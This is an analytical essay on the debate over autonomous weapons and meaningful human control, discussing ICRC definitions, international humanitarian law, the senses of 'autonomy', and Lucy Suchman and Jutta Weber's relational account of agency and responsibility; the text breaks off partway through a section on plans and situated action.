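# Autonomy and Meaningful Human Control in the Debate over Autonomous Weapons

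## What autonomous weapons are and what is in dispute

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Land mines fit this description, as do some close-in defences that shoot down incoming missiles and some munitions that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. Few of these resemble the robot soldier suggested by the term "killer robot", and they need not contain any artificial intelligence. Time passes between the last human action and the strike, and nobody chooses the particular target during that time. Since 2012, governments, lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have publicly debated whether this is acceptable, and what the people who activate such a weapon must know and be able to do to have meaningful control over it.

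### How an attack runs

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, describes the sequence in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). First, a person activates the weapon. Sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or a radio signal. Software, or a simple switch in a crude weapon, compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature, speed and heading of one type of military vehicle. If the reading matches, the weapon applies force without anyone reviewing the match.

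The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which object or person it will hit, or exactly when or where. The ICRC's explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* states that it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

The ICRC (2019) told government experts that the user's uncertainty grows as the task or surroundings become more complex, and as the weapon gets more freedom in time and space. A user can predict less about a weapon that roams over a town for a day than about one that guards a patch of empty sea for ten minutes. According to the ICRC, armed forces have mostly kept to the more predictable uses, typically against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator watching who can step in. Mines are the major exception. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as militaries develop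 swarms and "offensive" loitering munitions and widen the range of targets.

The remotely piloted drone is one of two technologies often confused with autonomous weapons. The American Predator has nobody aboard, but Williams and Scharre point out in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume they edited for NATO, that it needs an operator and a large ground crew, so the system as a whole is manned. The crew may be very far away, but a person still chooses the target and fires.

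The other is the decision-support system, software that proposes, ranks or assesses targets for people who then decide on the attack. The ICRC leaves such software out of its definition because a person decides between the recommendation and the strike. The definition does not settle how meaningful that decision is when the software has done most of the analysis, and separate evidence bears on that question.

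### The critical functions and the loop

Machines have long tracked possible targets, aimed weapons, timed their release and steered missiles. When a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft too distant to see, automation helps identify the aircraft and guide the missile, but the pilot decides to engage that aircraft. The dispute concerns selecting a target and applying force to it, which the ICRC calls the "critical functions".

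Autonomy in other functions, such as flying, is different from autonomy in selecting targets. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, remarks in his chapter of the NATO volume that hobby drones selling for under $1,000 could already take off, land and follow a moving object by themselves, which gave them more autonomy than the MQ-9 Reaper, a military drone. The hobby drones did not, however, select anyone to attack.

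For the relation between person and machine, writers on the subject use three labels.

| Label | What the person does | A real system |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The machine does its part, then stops and waits for a person | The Predator: an operator picks the target and fires |
| On the loop | The machine runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it | Close-in weapon systems, which defend against incoming missiles |
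| Out of the loop | The machine runs by itself and the person cannot intervene | The Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars and flies into one that fits its parameters |

The middle label, "on the loop," means that a person can stop the system, but it covers a wide range of situations, including ones where the person may not have time to do so. Williams and Scharre count at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive systems under human supervision. Militaries wanted these systems because a salvo of missiles or rockets leaves too little time for people to respond. The supervisors sit close by and can physically shut the system down if the software fails. This protects against a malfunction that goes on for some time, but much less against a single wrong shot, because the same speed that justifies the automation leaves a person little time to object.

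The labels also leave out how sophisticated the machine is and what task it does, which Scharre treats as separate dimensions of autonomy. In his example, a mine and a toaster both run on simple switches with nobody in the loop, and the mine is more dangerous only because of its task. A very sophisticated system may require human approval at every step, while a crude one may require none. He therefore thinks it is fruitless to ask when machines will reach "full autonomy". It is better to ask which tasks a person does, which a machine does, and how the person and the machine are related in each.

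Artificial intelligence still matters because users have a harder time foreseeing what a system will strike if it learns and changes how it works after activation. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

Even people who want much the same treaty disagree about how to describe the moment of the strike. *Targeting people* (2023), a briefing by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, says that an algorithm makes the decision to use force where a soldier would otherwise have made it. The ICRC, responding to similar claims by the weapons' proponents, says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The two groups agree on how the weapons work but mean different things by the decision. The campaigners mean the choice of a particular car or person, and the ICRC means the choice to attack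 at all. The ICRC's wording keeps the legal duty on the commander, where the law puts it, while the campaigners' wording draws attention to how little the commander may have chosen.

### Three duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict regardless of the weapon used. States reaffirmed in 2019 that it applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its duties come up often in the debate.

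*Distinction* means that an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Objects count as military objectives only while they contribute effectively to military action and their destruction offers a definite advantage. In an ICRC example, enemy soldiers have taken over some utility trucks, and an autonomous weapon set to strike those trucks carries a high risk of hitting similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Identifying lawful targets is even harder when the targets are people. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, the campaign group that put forward the demand for "meaningful human control", argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures and location.

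*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An enemy radar gives off the same signal on a bare hilltop as it does beside an occupied block of flats. A strike on the hilltop may easily satisfy the rule, but a strike beside the flats may be unlawful, depending on what destroying the radar would achieve that day.

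The rules on *precautions in attack* require attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a crew guiding a missile towards an army lorry sees a school bus pull up alongside, it may have to divert the missile. The ICRC argues that the rules may also require a commander to use a weapon that its crew can divert in this way instead of an autonomous one, where doing so is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians.

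All three duties depend on circumstances at the time and place of the strike, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge, at activation, every strike the weapon might make throughout its area and period of operation, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It adds that this is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. The argument assumes that an attack begins at activation, but the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts and whether several strikes make one attack or many. Even so, a later starting point would not give the user any more information, so the practical difficulty would remain.

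Scharre emphasizes that the law does not ban autonomous weapons as such, and that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is unlawful only where its user should expect to need that ability. The ICRC accepts that existing law permits some autonomous weapons. It still wants new binding rules, partly because states interpret the existing ones so differently. These would include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

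### Three senses of "autonomy"

The word "autonomy" causes a lot of confusion because it has different meanings for people and robots. For a person, it means self-government, the capacity to choose one's own goals and act on principles one accepts. For a robot, it usually means performing a task without outside help. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager traces how the technical meaning developed within robotics and moved far from the philosophical one. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the robotics sense, but it does not choose its own goals.

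In military use, autonomy can also mean a soldier's freedom to decide how to carry out an order. A lieutenant who is ordered to hold a bridge, and who knows why it matters, may decide where to place the guns and when to pull back, but may not change the objective. Superiors grant this freedom because the lieutenant understands the purpose of the order, knows the law, and will answer for what happens. A British defence ministry definition that Williams and Scharre reproduce applies this idea to machines by reserving "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, defined autonomy more broadly as self-directed action, whether by humans, machines or complex systems made up of both.

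The several meanings of "autonomous" cause trouble when an argument switches from one to another. The main danger, according to Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), is that the word describes how a robot works but is a normative term when applied to human beings, bound up with how they ought to live and how others ought to treat them. The inference from "this weapon is autonomous" to "the weapon made the decision" to "the weapon is to blame" therefore slips from the descriptive meaning to the normative one. A similar mistake can arise from the military sense of the word. A commander who thinks of a loitering munition as a subordinate may give it the trust that a good lieutenant has earned, although the munition does not understand any purpose and cannot be held legally accountable.

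Official prose can encourage people to read more into "autonomy" than its engineering sense. Suchman and Weber's *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) opens with a US Defense Department passage about progress from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous ones "able to make decisions". In engineering terms, the quoted phrase means that the machine selects between options without human approval, but many readers will take it to mean much more.

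Even whether autonomous weapons exist yet depends on the definition. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a scholarly volume, describes fully autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. The ICRC says that armed forces already use autonomous weapons. Both can be right, because the ICRC's definition requires only that a weapon perform the critical functions by itself, as a land mine does. A government that adopts the narrower definition can sincerely support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it has.

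Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, doubts that anyone can restore a correct usage of "autonomy", because a critic who cites Kant to correct roboticists could be corrected in turn by someone citing Herodotus, who wrote of political autonomy. He instead asks writers to keep the word's levels of meaning distinct. Wagner and Heinrichs (2024), in *Four notions of autonomy*, similarly warn of the pitfalls of conflating several concepts in debates between disciplines. Williams, in the NATO volume, would replace "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions", which is clumsy but forces the speaker to say which functions are autonomous.

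### Who takes part

*Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) dates the public debate to November 2012, when the US Defense Department released a policy on autonomy in weapons and Human Rights Watch released a report against "killer robots". Since 2014 the main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. States negotiate there on autonomous weapons through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most of the others want. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that the treaty's review conference of November 2026 gave the experts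 two more years and left open whether the outcome will be binding.

The states in the CCW disagree over whether existing law is adequate or new binding rules are necessary. The ICRC argues for new rules from within the law of war, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition campaigns for a treaty. Groups such as Article 36 supply much of the vocabulary. Militaries want faster reactions and weapons that keep working when an enemy jams communications, but they also have professional reasons to dislike losing command of their own fire. Scholars from law, philosophy, robotics and the social sciences supply most of the concepts, and some have also taken part in military policymaking or diplomatic meetings. Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy before he co-edited the NATO volume. Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University, gave her paper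 on autonomy to a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva, on a panel trying to agree on a working definition of the weapons.

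## Suchman and Weber: autonomy as a product of people and machines together

In 2016, the year of her Geneva paper, Suchman also published *Human–machine autonomies* with Jutta Weber, a scholar of science and technology at Paderborn University. They think autonomy arises within particular arrangements of people and machines, and belongs to neither the weapon nor its operator alone. Most definitions, by contrast, describe autonomy as something a weapon has to some degree. *Crossing the line*, a Geographical Imaginations blog post recommending the chapter, reproduces their long abstract, which begins with the history of robotics, then discusses a Pentagon planning document and a theory of agency, and ends with responsibility.

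If autonomy is a property of the weapon, a regulator can assess it by inspecting the weapon. If it depends on how people and machines are arranged, the regulator also has to look at crews, data links, time limits and orders, because one army may keep adequate control over a type of missile that another army does not control at all.

### Whether automation was bound to happen

Suchman and Weber begin by describing the automation of weapons as the effect of practices that people could carry out differently, rather than an "inevitable 'advancement' of which we are the interested observers". They want people to intervene urgently. The practices would include writing requirements, funding laboratories, staging tests and describing the results to the press.

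Suchman and Weber open their chapter with a Pentagon passage that illustrates the attitude they oppose. In it, the Defense Department writes that research and development "are advancing" and that it "will continue to carefully consider the implications of these advancements". The Department pays for much of that research, but this wording presents it as a thoughtful observer. Some commentators went further. The Aviationist (2013), a military aviation site, called the Pentagon's plan an obvious move that would also reduce drone mishaps, which it blamed mostly on human error. Naam, a technologist who had spent 13 years at Microsoft, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the campaign to take people out of unmanned systems was inevitable.

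The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) itself gives more ordinary reasons: the usefulness of drones in recent wars, tight budgets, and a strategic shift towards Asia and the Pacific, where an enemy may contest access. It also reports that the president's 2014 budget proposed cutting research and procurement money for unmanned aircraft by 33.4% from the year before. Such a cut is a government's choice, which makes the development of these aircraft hard to describe as a natural process.

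Suchman (2025), in *Il/legal War*, a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describes a loop. Planners justify automation by the need to fight faster and by the vulnerability of the complex networks on which modern forces rely. Automation then makes the fighting even faster and the networks more complex, which planners use to justify more automation.

Suchman also recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, a computer-run shield against nuclear missiles that the United States planned in the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas distinguished between software that carries out its specification and software that can determine whether the specification fits the situation. Testers can check the first kind in simulation, but they could have checked the second only under conditions close to a real nuclear attack. Suchman counts this problem among the reasons why the government ended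 the programme.

The precedent is encouraging for opponents of automation, but it doesn't remove the pressure of an arms race. The shield was also enormously expensive, and it outlived the Cold War that had justified it. A government that expects its rivals to automate may see no safe way to stop by itself, which makes automation close to inevitable for that government, even though nothing in the technology does. The natural remedy is an agreement that changes what several governments do at once. Suchman thinks such agreements are worth having even when powerful states resist or violate them, because treaties on other weapons have still changed what states consider acceptable.

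Norms can also shift without any agreement. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* argues that remote warfare has already set precedents, gradually, for giving up meaningful human control. Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that release force without human approval in the last stage of flight, although crews usually operate such munitions with approval. If those reports are right, soldiers under pressure have reduced human control over the use of force while diplomats were still trying to define how much is required.

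### Two sciences that rebuilt the self-contained agent

Suchman and Weber next trace the idea of an autonomous machine to the philosophy behind artificial intelligence. Enlightenment thinkers pictured a person as a self-contained individual who perceives the world, reasons about it inwardly and then acts on it. According to Suchman and Weber, cybernetics and behaviour-based robotics both challenged this picture but then reproduced parts of it in their machines.

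Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, is the study of how animals and machines steer themselves by feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. *What Is/Was Cybernetics?*, an essay on the field, discusses an early paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. They explained purpose as behaviour that feedback guides towards a goal. One of their examples was a target-seeking torpedo, which picks up a signal from a ship and corrects its course as the signal changes.

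This account of purpose doesn't require a reasoner inside the machine. The steering depends on a loop that runs through the water and the ship as well as the torpedo. Even so, the three men brought back the idea of a self-contained agent by classing the torpedo as a machine with a purpose of its own and leaving the crew who wanted the ship sunk out of their description.

Historians have noticed the same ambivalence in Wiener, who had worked on automatic gun control during the war. A text that Schultz (1999) posted to the mailing list Nettime presents cybernetics as an attempt to extend the liberal self into the machine, and adds that the two did not fit together smoothly. It draws on the historian Otto Mayr, who argued that ideas about self-regulation had helped Europeans move from authoritarian political philosophy towards democracy and decentralised control. People who thought of a system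 as self-regulating felt able to leave it to work on its own, an attitude that was attractive when applied to citizens but is more worrying when applied to weapons.

Behaviour-based robotics began in the mid-1980s as a reaction against robots that planned everything in advance. Shakey, a research robot of the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them and worked out a plan before moving. Rodney Brooks and others instead linked sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis had no central plan for walking. Simple controllers moved and adjusted its legs, and a gait emerged as they interacted with each other and with the ground.

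Brooks's robots also have no inner reasoner, but again something like one returns. Calling them "creatures", as Brooks did, makes it easy to see each robot as an individual getting about in the world by itself, and to forget the people who chose its behaviours, charged its batteries and cleared the floor.

In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Suchman also warns about the phrase "sense, think and act", which roboticists apply to very different machines. It can describe an assembly-line arm that works at a fixed spot, in surroundings engineers have arranged to suit its sensors, where a failure kills nobody. Such an arm owes much of its success to the people who prepared the factory. The phrase can also suggest open-ended perception in an unfamiliar place, with lethal consequences.

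A concept's awkward origins do not make it false. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot will run out of power has good reason to consider the robot on its own. But considering only the robot is a poor way to determine who controls an attack, because it leaves out most of the people who might.

### The same picture in a Pentagon plan

Suchman and Weber illustrate their case with a close reading of the Roadmap, especially its plans for future autonomous weapons. The document sets out a 25-year technological vision. Its planners list "autonomy and cognitive behavior" among six technologies of interest, alongside communications and weaponry. They divide the development of autonomy into a present state (2013–2017), a middle term (2017–2022) and a long term that overlaps the middle one, since it starts "beyond 2020". They schedule smaller batteries in a similar chart. Autonomy thus appears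 as a component that the machine will acquire by a certain date. The planners also want future systems to be more automated and to need fewer people to operate and support them.

The previous edition, the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, distinguished automatic from autonomous systems in a passage Suchman quotes in her 2025 chapter. An automatic system follows its programming and cannot choose its goal or its path to a given goal, whereas an autonomous one is "self-directed toward a goal", even in unpredictable situations. That is close to the cyberneticists' account of the torpedo. Suchman objects that the laws supposed to govern such a system require judgement that programmers cannot write into code. This argument is separate from the one about where autonomy lies.

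Parts of the Roadmap that have nothing to do with autonomy also contain good evidence for Suchman and Weber's view. One passage deals with secret data on board an aircraft. The crew of a manned aircraft can follow an emergency plan and destroy the storage media before an enemy gets hold of them. A drone carries no crew, so the US Department of Defense wanted a device that would make the data unreadable at the push of a button, or even by an autonomous command. Somebody then has to load the encryption keys, the National Security Agency has to approve the device, and staff need a procedure for recovering the data afterwards. Removing the crew from the aircraft shifted the work to other people, in other places and at other times.

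Similarly, a researcher who has studied robots in the deep ocean, aviation and space told Robohub that the Predator's designers first envisioned a drone that could fly without any human assistance, but that Predators ended up requiring hundreds of people to operate.

Some engineers have also been impatient with the Pentagon's vocabulary. After an advisory board to the Pentagon reported on the role of autonomy, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* to correct widespread misconceptions. They planned to follow their criticism with a constructive approach to design centred on the people who work with the machines. So someone can think "autonomous system" is a poor description of what is being built without accepting feminist theory or wanting a ban.

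The planning language has since changed somewhat. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) lists human-machine collaboration alongside autonomy among the main themes of the Roadmap for 2017–2042, and the edition for 2013–2038 already had a section on teaming manned and unmanned systems. This answers part of the criticism, but planners can still overlook the dependence if they imagine a team as two finished agents working side by side. Suchman's practical test in 2025 is that teaming works only if designers preserve the time people need to exercise control.

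### Agency as an effect of practices

Suchman and Weber replace the idea of a self-contained agent with one drawn from feminist work in science and technology studies, a field that examines how people make knowledge and machines and how both shape social life. They treat agency, the capacity to act and make a difference, as an effect of what people say and do with things, whereas the usual view is that a person, or perhaps a machine, has this capacity and brings it into each situation. What people say and do with things sometimes joins humans and machines together and sometimes distinguishes between them.

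One of the epigraphs in Suchman and Weber's chapter comes from Karen Barad, a feminist theorist trained in physics. Barad's best-known argument starts from quantum physics, where light behaves like a wave with one experimental apparatus and like a particle with another. Following the physicist Niels Bohr, Barad concludes that the property belongs to the light and the apparatus together. Barad then extends the idea beyond physics, arguing that people and things acquire their boundaries and capacities through the practices that involve them. That is a large step, and readers may reject it, but the epigraph rests on the more modest idea that people are responsible for their world because they help to shape the practices that produce it.

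Suchman had come to a relational view through her work on photocopiers. As she recalls in Gross and Suchman (2021), she began studying human-machine interaction around a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. She filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help program. The program could register only a few events, such as a button press, while the users tried to guess from the display what they were supposed to do. Making the copies correctly depended on both the users and the program. When the copies came out wrong, the users had often been following a different procedure from the program, and explaining the failure would have required both the film of the users and the record of the machine.

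Later, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman (2006) proposed asking how people treat humans and machines as similar or different in practice, and with what consequences, instead of arguing over the status of human-like machines. Suchman and Thimm (2024) apply this position to what they call "so-called machine autonomy" in an interview whose title summarizes it, *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans*.

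Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, grants that machines are not autonomous in the human sense, but doubts that humans are either, since both rely heavily on things outside themselves. Dahlin, in *Dancing around 'autonomy' in AI/human encounters*, did fieldwork with people who use artificial intelligence and found that they credit a system with some autonomous features in one situation and deny it autonomy in another. Soldiers and officials may do the same, in which case whether they call a weapon "autonomous" would depend on their situation as well as on the weapon.

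An obvious objection is that a soldier who can recognise a man trying to surrender seems to keep that ability when she changes units, while a missile seems to lack it wherever it is used. Suchman agrees that people and machines differ. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* she describes human autonomy as the ability to direct oneself where no rule fully specifies the conditions, and argues that a machine needs its designers to specify those conditions. A few pages later she writes that autonomy is best understood "not as an individual capacity", whether human or machine.

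These statements conflict unless we take the relational claim in a weaker sense, to mean that people have abilities machines lack and that the arrangement of people and machines determines whether people can use those abilities. An officer with excellent judgement but only two seconds to decide can't, in practice, use that judgement. This weaker claim is easier to defend than Barad's, and I doubt that the case for human control needs a stronger one.

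Suchman and Weber therefore want analysts to look beyond the machine and examine weapon systems as sociotechnical, meaning that their social and technical parts work together and can be understood only together. They use the term "human-machine configuration" for a particular arrangement of people, devices, procedures and institutions that makes some actions possible and others not. The question for a weapon is what its configuration allows the people in it to know, to stop and to be held responsible for.

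### One missile test described twice

A test of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin developed for the US military, is a clear example. Geographical Imaginations quotes the *New York Times* account. A B-1 bomber launched the missile off the coast of Southern California, and the pilots directed it at first. Halfway to its destination it stopped communicating, and then, "without human oversight, the missile decided which of three ships to attack". It dropped to just above the water and hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter.

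In this version, the missile does everything of interest. It cuts the link, decides and strikes, and the pilots disappear from the story by the middle.

The same test can also be described as the act of a configuration of people and machines. Engineers chose the sensors and the features the software would use to tell ships apart. Test planners picked the stretch of sea and made sure that nobody was aboard the freighter. They also arranged for the missile to fly on without its link, which was a large part of the test's purpose. The pilots flew to the release point and steered the missile for the first half of its flight. The software then sorted three ships by criteria that people had given it. Pentagon officials described the weapon as semi-autonomous and argued that humans were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions. Some of this account is inference, because Lockheed and the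 Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which first developed the missile, declined to explain how it selects targets, and that information is classified.

Both versions fit the facts, and in both no person picks the freighter. The fuller version identifies people who can be asked who set the criteria, whether the pilots knew them when they released the weapon, and whether anyone could have called it back, but it doesn't make the missile a guided one. Secrecy also matters, because an outsider who cannot learn how the missile selects its target cannot judge whether the pilots understood what they were launching.

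Configurations can be compared, so describing them need not blur the difference that the debate is about, even though every missile has engineers, planners and pilots. Suppose the planners had kept the link open and given an operator a clear picture of the three ships and a minute to redirect the missile. The hardware would be nearly the same, but a person could have redirected the missile, which no one could do in the actual test. A description of the configuration records this difference, which the labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" leave out.

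People who sell weapons may prefer to present the machine itself as intelligent. At a trade fair in Tel Aviv in 2014, Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries presented a loitering munition as a drone that "thinks and decides for itself". According to the report that Geographical Imaginations quotes, he added that it could even surprise an operator who was not totally clear on its logic. Such surprise depends on the operator's knowledge as much as on the drone. An army could respond by training the operator, simplifying the logic, or not buying the drone.

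The Signal's *Terminators* (2025), an interview with Suchman, opens with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan forces used in March 2020, and calls the operation the first known use of "killer robots" to hunt people. The UN report it quotes found that people had programmed the weapons to attack without requiring a data link to the operator. This established what the weapons could do, but it does not alone establish that a drone selected and killed a particular person in that operation. Readers can easily miss this difference when a headline describes robots hunting people.

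### Whether blame dissolves

If agency belongs to a configuration, it may seem that nobody in it is to blame. The commander could say the software chose the target, the programmer could say the commander launched the weapon, and both could cite Suchman and Weber and say the configuration did it. That would be an embarrassing result for a theory meant to strengthen the case against autonomous weapons.

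Suchman and Weber anticipate this danger. They argue that human and machine agency are inseparable in present-day war fighting, but that it is still necessary to mark out human agency and responsibility in politics, law and ethics. Their model is feminist projects that take apart categorical distinctions while recognising the effects those distinctions have had. A feminist may argue, for example, that much of the difference between men and women is a product of custom, and still count how many women a firm promotes, because the distinction has consequences that someone has to answer for.

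On this reading, people single out the responsible humans for a purpose. A court has good reasons to do this, because it can ask a colonel what she knew and why she went ahead, and can punish her or order compensation, none of which it can do with a missile. Describing agency as shared between people and machines doesn't prevent the court from holding her responsible, just as describing how a bank's departments depend on each other doesn't prevent a fraud trial.

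In her 2025 chapter, Suchman asks what conditions a particular configuration provides for human responsibility and accountability, a question that can be raised before anything goes wrong. If no one in the configuration will have the information, time and authority to answer for a strike, the configuration is defective. It would seem to follow, although she does not state it as a rule, that the people who designed and approved it bear some responsibility. A commander who blames the configuration therefore gives the court a reason to ask who those people were.

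Looking for one responsible individual can also let others escape blame. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), an opinion piece from the American left, accuses companies and militaries of preserving just enough procedural "human control" to deflect responsibility. If a junior operator has to approve a strike without any real chance to examine it, the institution can use that approval to shift blame onto the operator. A wider unit of analysis includes the people who put the operator in that position. The charge is polemical, and whether a given military behaves this way is an empirical question, but the possibility is enough to show that requiring a person to approve a strike doesn't guarantee accountability.

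I think the reply succeeds against the charge that blame disappears, but it is much less helpful for deciding how to divide blame. A criminal court needs to establish what a particular person knew and intended. Tracing the configuration of people and machines identifies witnesses and suspects, but it doesn't establish anyone's guilt. Fifty people may each have made a small and reasonable contribution to a terrible result. Suchman and Weber's account doesn't solve that problem, which theories of the responsibility gap (a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible) address directly.

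### From control of a weapon to control over war

An analyst who moves from the missile to the crew, and from the crew to the planners, has no obvious place to stop. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Suchman follows the chain up to the decision to go to war. She calls the demand for meaningful human control vital to limiting further automation, but objects that it leaves in place the assumption that people can wage war in a rational and controlled way. She cites the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that the idea of a legal or just war relies on controllable instruments of destruction, and that uncontrollability is part of their destructiveness. Demanding better control over weapons might therefore help to make war look cleaner than it can be.

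Suchman therefore asks what meaningful control would mean for the actions of military institutions themselves. The relevant humans would include everyone in whose name a government fights. Control might mean preventing an illegal war, holding war criminals to account, or refusing to deploy a weapon because the war is illegal.

Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which the US National Security Agency sought British help in monitoring the private communications of UN delegates, to gain leverage for a Security Council resolution supporting war. The *Observer* published the story on 2 March 2003. Gun confessed to spare her colleagues from interrogation, and the authorities charged her under the Official Secrets Act. The government abandoned the prosecution in 2004, after her lawyer warned that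 the defence would demand official documents to challenge the legality of the invasion. The invasion had gone ahead despite the leak and huge demonstrations around the world. Suchman concludes that meaningful democratic control requires accountability for starting wars, institutions able to enforce it, and the dismantling of structures invested in keeping war going.

The extension strengthens the original demand in one respect. Even with perfect control over each strike, people carrying out an unlawful invasion would still be killing for an unlawful purpose, and a soldier who can veto a target has no say over that purpose. Weapons may also affect the decision to fight. Naam, who thought unmanned systems were inevitable, also told AFCEA that they increase the temptation to engage in conflict where the United States would not send soldiers, and gave drone strikes in Yemen as an example. If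 he is right, a government that removes its own people from danger also removes one reason for voters and legislators to ask questions. Control over the weapon would then be connected to control over the war, and it would be reasonable to ask about both before buying the weapon.

But Suchman's wider demand is much harder to apply. A tester can measure how many seconds an operator has to veto an attack and what the screen shows, but there is no comparable test of whether a country's people have meaningful control over going to war. Elections and parliamentary votes could serve as tests, but many American voters supported the invasion of Iraq, so a democratic decision might have produced the same war. The failures of intelligence, law and diplomacy that Suchman describes in the Iraq case also had nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

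The law of war applies to both sides whatever the reasons for the conflict, and separate rules govern whether a state may use force at all. Lawyers keep these apart to protect people caught up in the fighting, because if the lawfulness of an attack depended on the justice of the war, each side would consider its own war just and claim more latitude. Suchman does not propose to relax the rules for anyone, but a treaty that used "meaningful human control" to address both questions would risk confusing them. The CCW, which restricts particular weapons, would also be an odd place to settle who may start a war.

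The two demands therefore work better kept separate than combined into one standard. Negotiators in Geneva can require that people understand and limit what a weapon will strike, and check whether a given configuration allows this. Citizens and legislatures can insist on a say before their government fights, and ask whether a weapon that puts none of their country's soldiers at risk has made it easier for the government to bypass them.

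## Whether the judgement the law requires can be programmed

In April 2016 Suchman told the CCW's experts that no weapon can lawfully select human targets by itself, because nobody can program the judgement that the law of war requires. This claim is about what machines can do, so it could be right even if she and Weber were wrong that autonomy belongs to people and machines together. If it is right, existing law already forbids such weapons, and a treaty would only have to make that explicit.

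She limited the claim to weapons that select people, or occupied buildings and vehicles, as targets. She excluded defences that react to an unambiguous signal from an incoming unmanned device, so a gun that shoots down missiles at sea is not a counterexample.

### The argument in steps

The core of the testimony comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Military rules, including the rule of distinction, presuppose an ability to apply them that the rules cannot spell out.
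2. A machine can direct itself only if its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions under which it should take each action.
3. IHL gives no definition of a civilian that designers could turn into a recognition algorithm.
4. Therefore weapons that select human targets by themselves cannot comply with IHL, and states should prohibit them.

The ability in the first premise is what soldiers call situational awareness, the understanding of an actual situation that a person needs to apply a general rule to it. A US Army text that Suchman cites extends it to political, cultural, economic and demographic factors as well as military ones. An order to "fire only on combatants" contains none of this understanding, so the soldier has to supply it.

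The argument has a gap between the third premise and the conclusion. The treaties may lack a usable definition, but designers could try to get one from somewhere else, such as the past decisions of experienced soldiers and lawyers. Suchman has to show that this would fail too, but her claims vary in strength. In the summary she refers to "serious doubts" about whether lawful autonomous weapons are feasible, while in the last paragraph she says that they cannot be built. She also says the argument rests on empirical evidence, but we can't establish that nobody will ever build something from the fact that nobody has built it yet.

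Her remarks on the burden of proof are easier to defend. She wants the people who propose such a weapon to show that it can tell lawful human targets from unlawful ones, and she does not accept general reports of progress in artificial intelligence as evidence. On that view, a government should not field the weapon until someone has shown that it can make this distinction, even if later technology might make that possible.

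### Plans, canoes and orders

The first premise comes from Suchman's book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). At the time, many artificial intelligence researchers thought of a plan as a set of instructions that produces behaviour, much as a program produces output. Suchman thought this misdescribed how people use plans. One of her examples is a canoeist who studies some rapids from above and decides to keep left past one rock and then cut right. Once in the current, the canoeist responds to the water with whatever skill she has. The plan doesn't determine her strokes, but it helps by putting her in a good position to use that skill.

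Suchman says that people who write military orders and legal rules leave them vague because they cannot know the exact conditions of a fight in advance. She thinks this vagueness is an advantage when the people following them are competent. A rule that left nothing to judgement would fail in any situation its writers hadn't foreseen.

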